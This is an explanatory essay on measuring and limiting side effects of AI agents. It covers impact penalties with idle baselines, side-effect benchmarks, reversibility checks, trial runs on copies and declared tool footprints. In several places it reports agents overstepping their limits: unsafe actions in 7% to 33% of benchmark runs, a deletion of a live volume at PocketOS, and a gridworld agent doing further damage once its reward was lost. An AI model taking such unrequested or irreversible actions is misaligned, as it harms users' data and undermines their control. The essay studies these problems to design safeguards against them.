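The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A broken vase, for example, can't hold flowers. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for its ability to complete a possible future task, averaged over all the goal states it might have to reach. A goal n steps away contributes γⁿ to that average.

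On its own, this reward would also lead the agent to take the sushi, because some future task might need it. The researchers therefore compare the agent, which needs n steps to reach a goal, with a second agent that has done nothing so far and needs n′. Where actions have predictable results, the goal then contributes γ^max(n, n′) to the reward. With γ = 0.9, n = 3 and n′ = 5, that is 0.59 instead of 0.73, so the agent gains nothing by being better placed than the idle one. If the idle agent could never reach the goal, as with uneaten sushi, the contribution is zero. The researchers proved that in these predictable worlds, an agent with no task can do no better than follow the idle baseline, so it has no reason to interfere.

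In those worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it justifies the earlier penalty more than it replaces it. Exact calculation avoided all side effects on the boards where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, an agent that used a neural network to estimate the reward caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward. In the sushi restaurant, adding the idle agent reduced interference from 0.64 incidents per attempt to 0.05.

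People could instead teach the agent what to avoid. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that feedback alone would teach a general rule, because that would depend on how varied the training situations were. They preferred to combine feedback with a general rule, for example by using feedback to set how much each state matters.

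Language models have shifted this argument in favour of learning. They first learn from a large amount of human writing, in which people rarely approve of careless damage, and developers then train them on human judgements. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer harmful outcomes than the GPT-5.6 models even without a confirmation policy, and no one had to define a distance between states. But it still caused some, and the model doesn't learn from training about effects that a tool's interface leaves out.

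### Measuring unrequested changes by language-model agents

A gridworld provides a way to predict the result of each action and a safe default, both of which a working agent lacks. A language model can easily do nothing, by making no tool call, but it can't simulate an airline's booking system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty modelled on AUP to a language-model agent in a text adventure. This cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward, but they still had to designate a safe action at every step.

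Most work on language-model agents measures side effects after a run, by comparing the final state with an expected one. Kovalenko and Redchych describe several such benchmarks. AppWorld runs an agent's code against nine simulated applications, then runs tests on the final database, which also catch unwanted changes. WorkBench reports a side effect whenever the agent's changes to a database differ from the correct ones. ClawsBench (2026) uses mock email, calendar and document services, and found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs even when the agents had full supporting software.

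These benchmarks avoid the baseline problem because the task writer also supplies the right answer, but they can still miss effects outside the state they compare. For example, the Berkeley leaderboard ignores a simulated file system's current directory, so it doesn't detect that an agent has moved to the wrong folder unless a later call reveals it.

Another approach is to check only whether an action is reversible. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, a 2021 method learns this from the order of events. If many recordings show vases breaking and none show the reverse, a program can infer that breaking a vase is permanent. POLAR, a 2026 system for language-model agents, blocks calls that are hard to reverse.

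In the gridworlds, rewarding reversibility failed when the task required an irreversible action, because the agent had then lost the reward and had nothing more to lose by doing further damage. A host that judges each call separately doesn't have this problem, since allowing the agent to send one email doesn't also allow it to delete a folder. The host still needs to consider the scale of the damage, because breaking an egg and setting fire to the kitchen are both irreversible.

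A host can also try a call on a copy of the user's files before changing the originals. The untouched originals then show what would have happened without the call, so the host doesn't have to predict it. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared states before and after calls, they had to leave out four items, including a clock reading and the random-number generators, because these, like a spinning fan, can change regardless of the call.

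### Using a footprint as the baseline

The approaches need different things and miss different things:

| Approach | What somebody must supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on change | A model of the world and a baseline | Harm through other agents, and anything outside the model |
| Comparison with an expected final state | The correct result of each task | Anything outside the compared state, and damage repaired before the end |
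| Declaration | The effects a tool may or may not have | Effects that nobody named, unless the declaration rules out everything else |

A penalty on side effects needs no list of them, but it can't tell the result a user asked for from damage along the way. A declared footprint lets us tell them apart. Let C be everything that changed when a host ran a call with arguments x on a copy, and let D(x) be the declared footprint. The unrequested changes are those in C but not in D(x).

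Suppose the host runs `write_file` on a copy of the project with the path `tests/test_login.py`, and records any attempt to use the network:

| Observed effect | In the footprint `file:{path}`? | Host's response |
|---|---|---|
| Creates `tests/test_login.py` | Yes | Accept |
| Adds the text to the agent's long-term memory | No | Ask the user |
| Tries to contact the metrics service | No | Block and report |

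Nobody else works on the copy, so the host has no reason to treat a colleague's edit to the real project as a side effect of the call and reverse it.

A footprint would also settle the two cases that no general baseline handled. The penalty would compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning, excluding whatever the task's footprint covers. In the rescue, the footprint covers the vase, so its survival no longer counts as a deviation and the agent has no reason to put it back. In the shopping trip, the footprint covers the agent's position and the door but not the vase, so the agent still has a reason to close the door. The remedy is incomplete, because an agent allowed to change the rescued vase could also drop it without penalty.

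A broad footprint such as `file:*` makes every change to a file look intended, and developers who want to avoid warnings have a reason to declare one. The host can counter this by treating an effect as intended only if it falls within both the tool's footprint and what the user's request plausibly covers. The host can't do a trial run when the effect happens on somebody else's server and the provider offers no preview.

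The older research is still useful for comparing actions within a tool's footprint. At PocketOS, the footprint of `volumeDelete` covered deleting the live volume as well as deleting an empty test volume. The two deletions differ in how much the company could no longer do afterwards, which relative reachability and AUP try to measure. A host can estimate this roughly without either formula by checking whether a backup exists, how many records would disappear and whether other programs depend on them. It can then ask for approval when the loss would be large.
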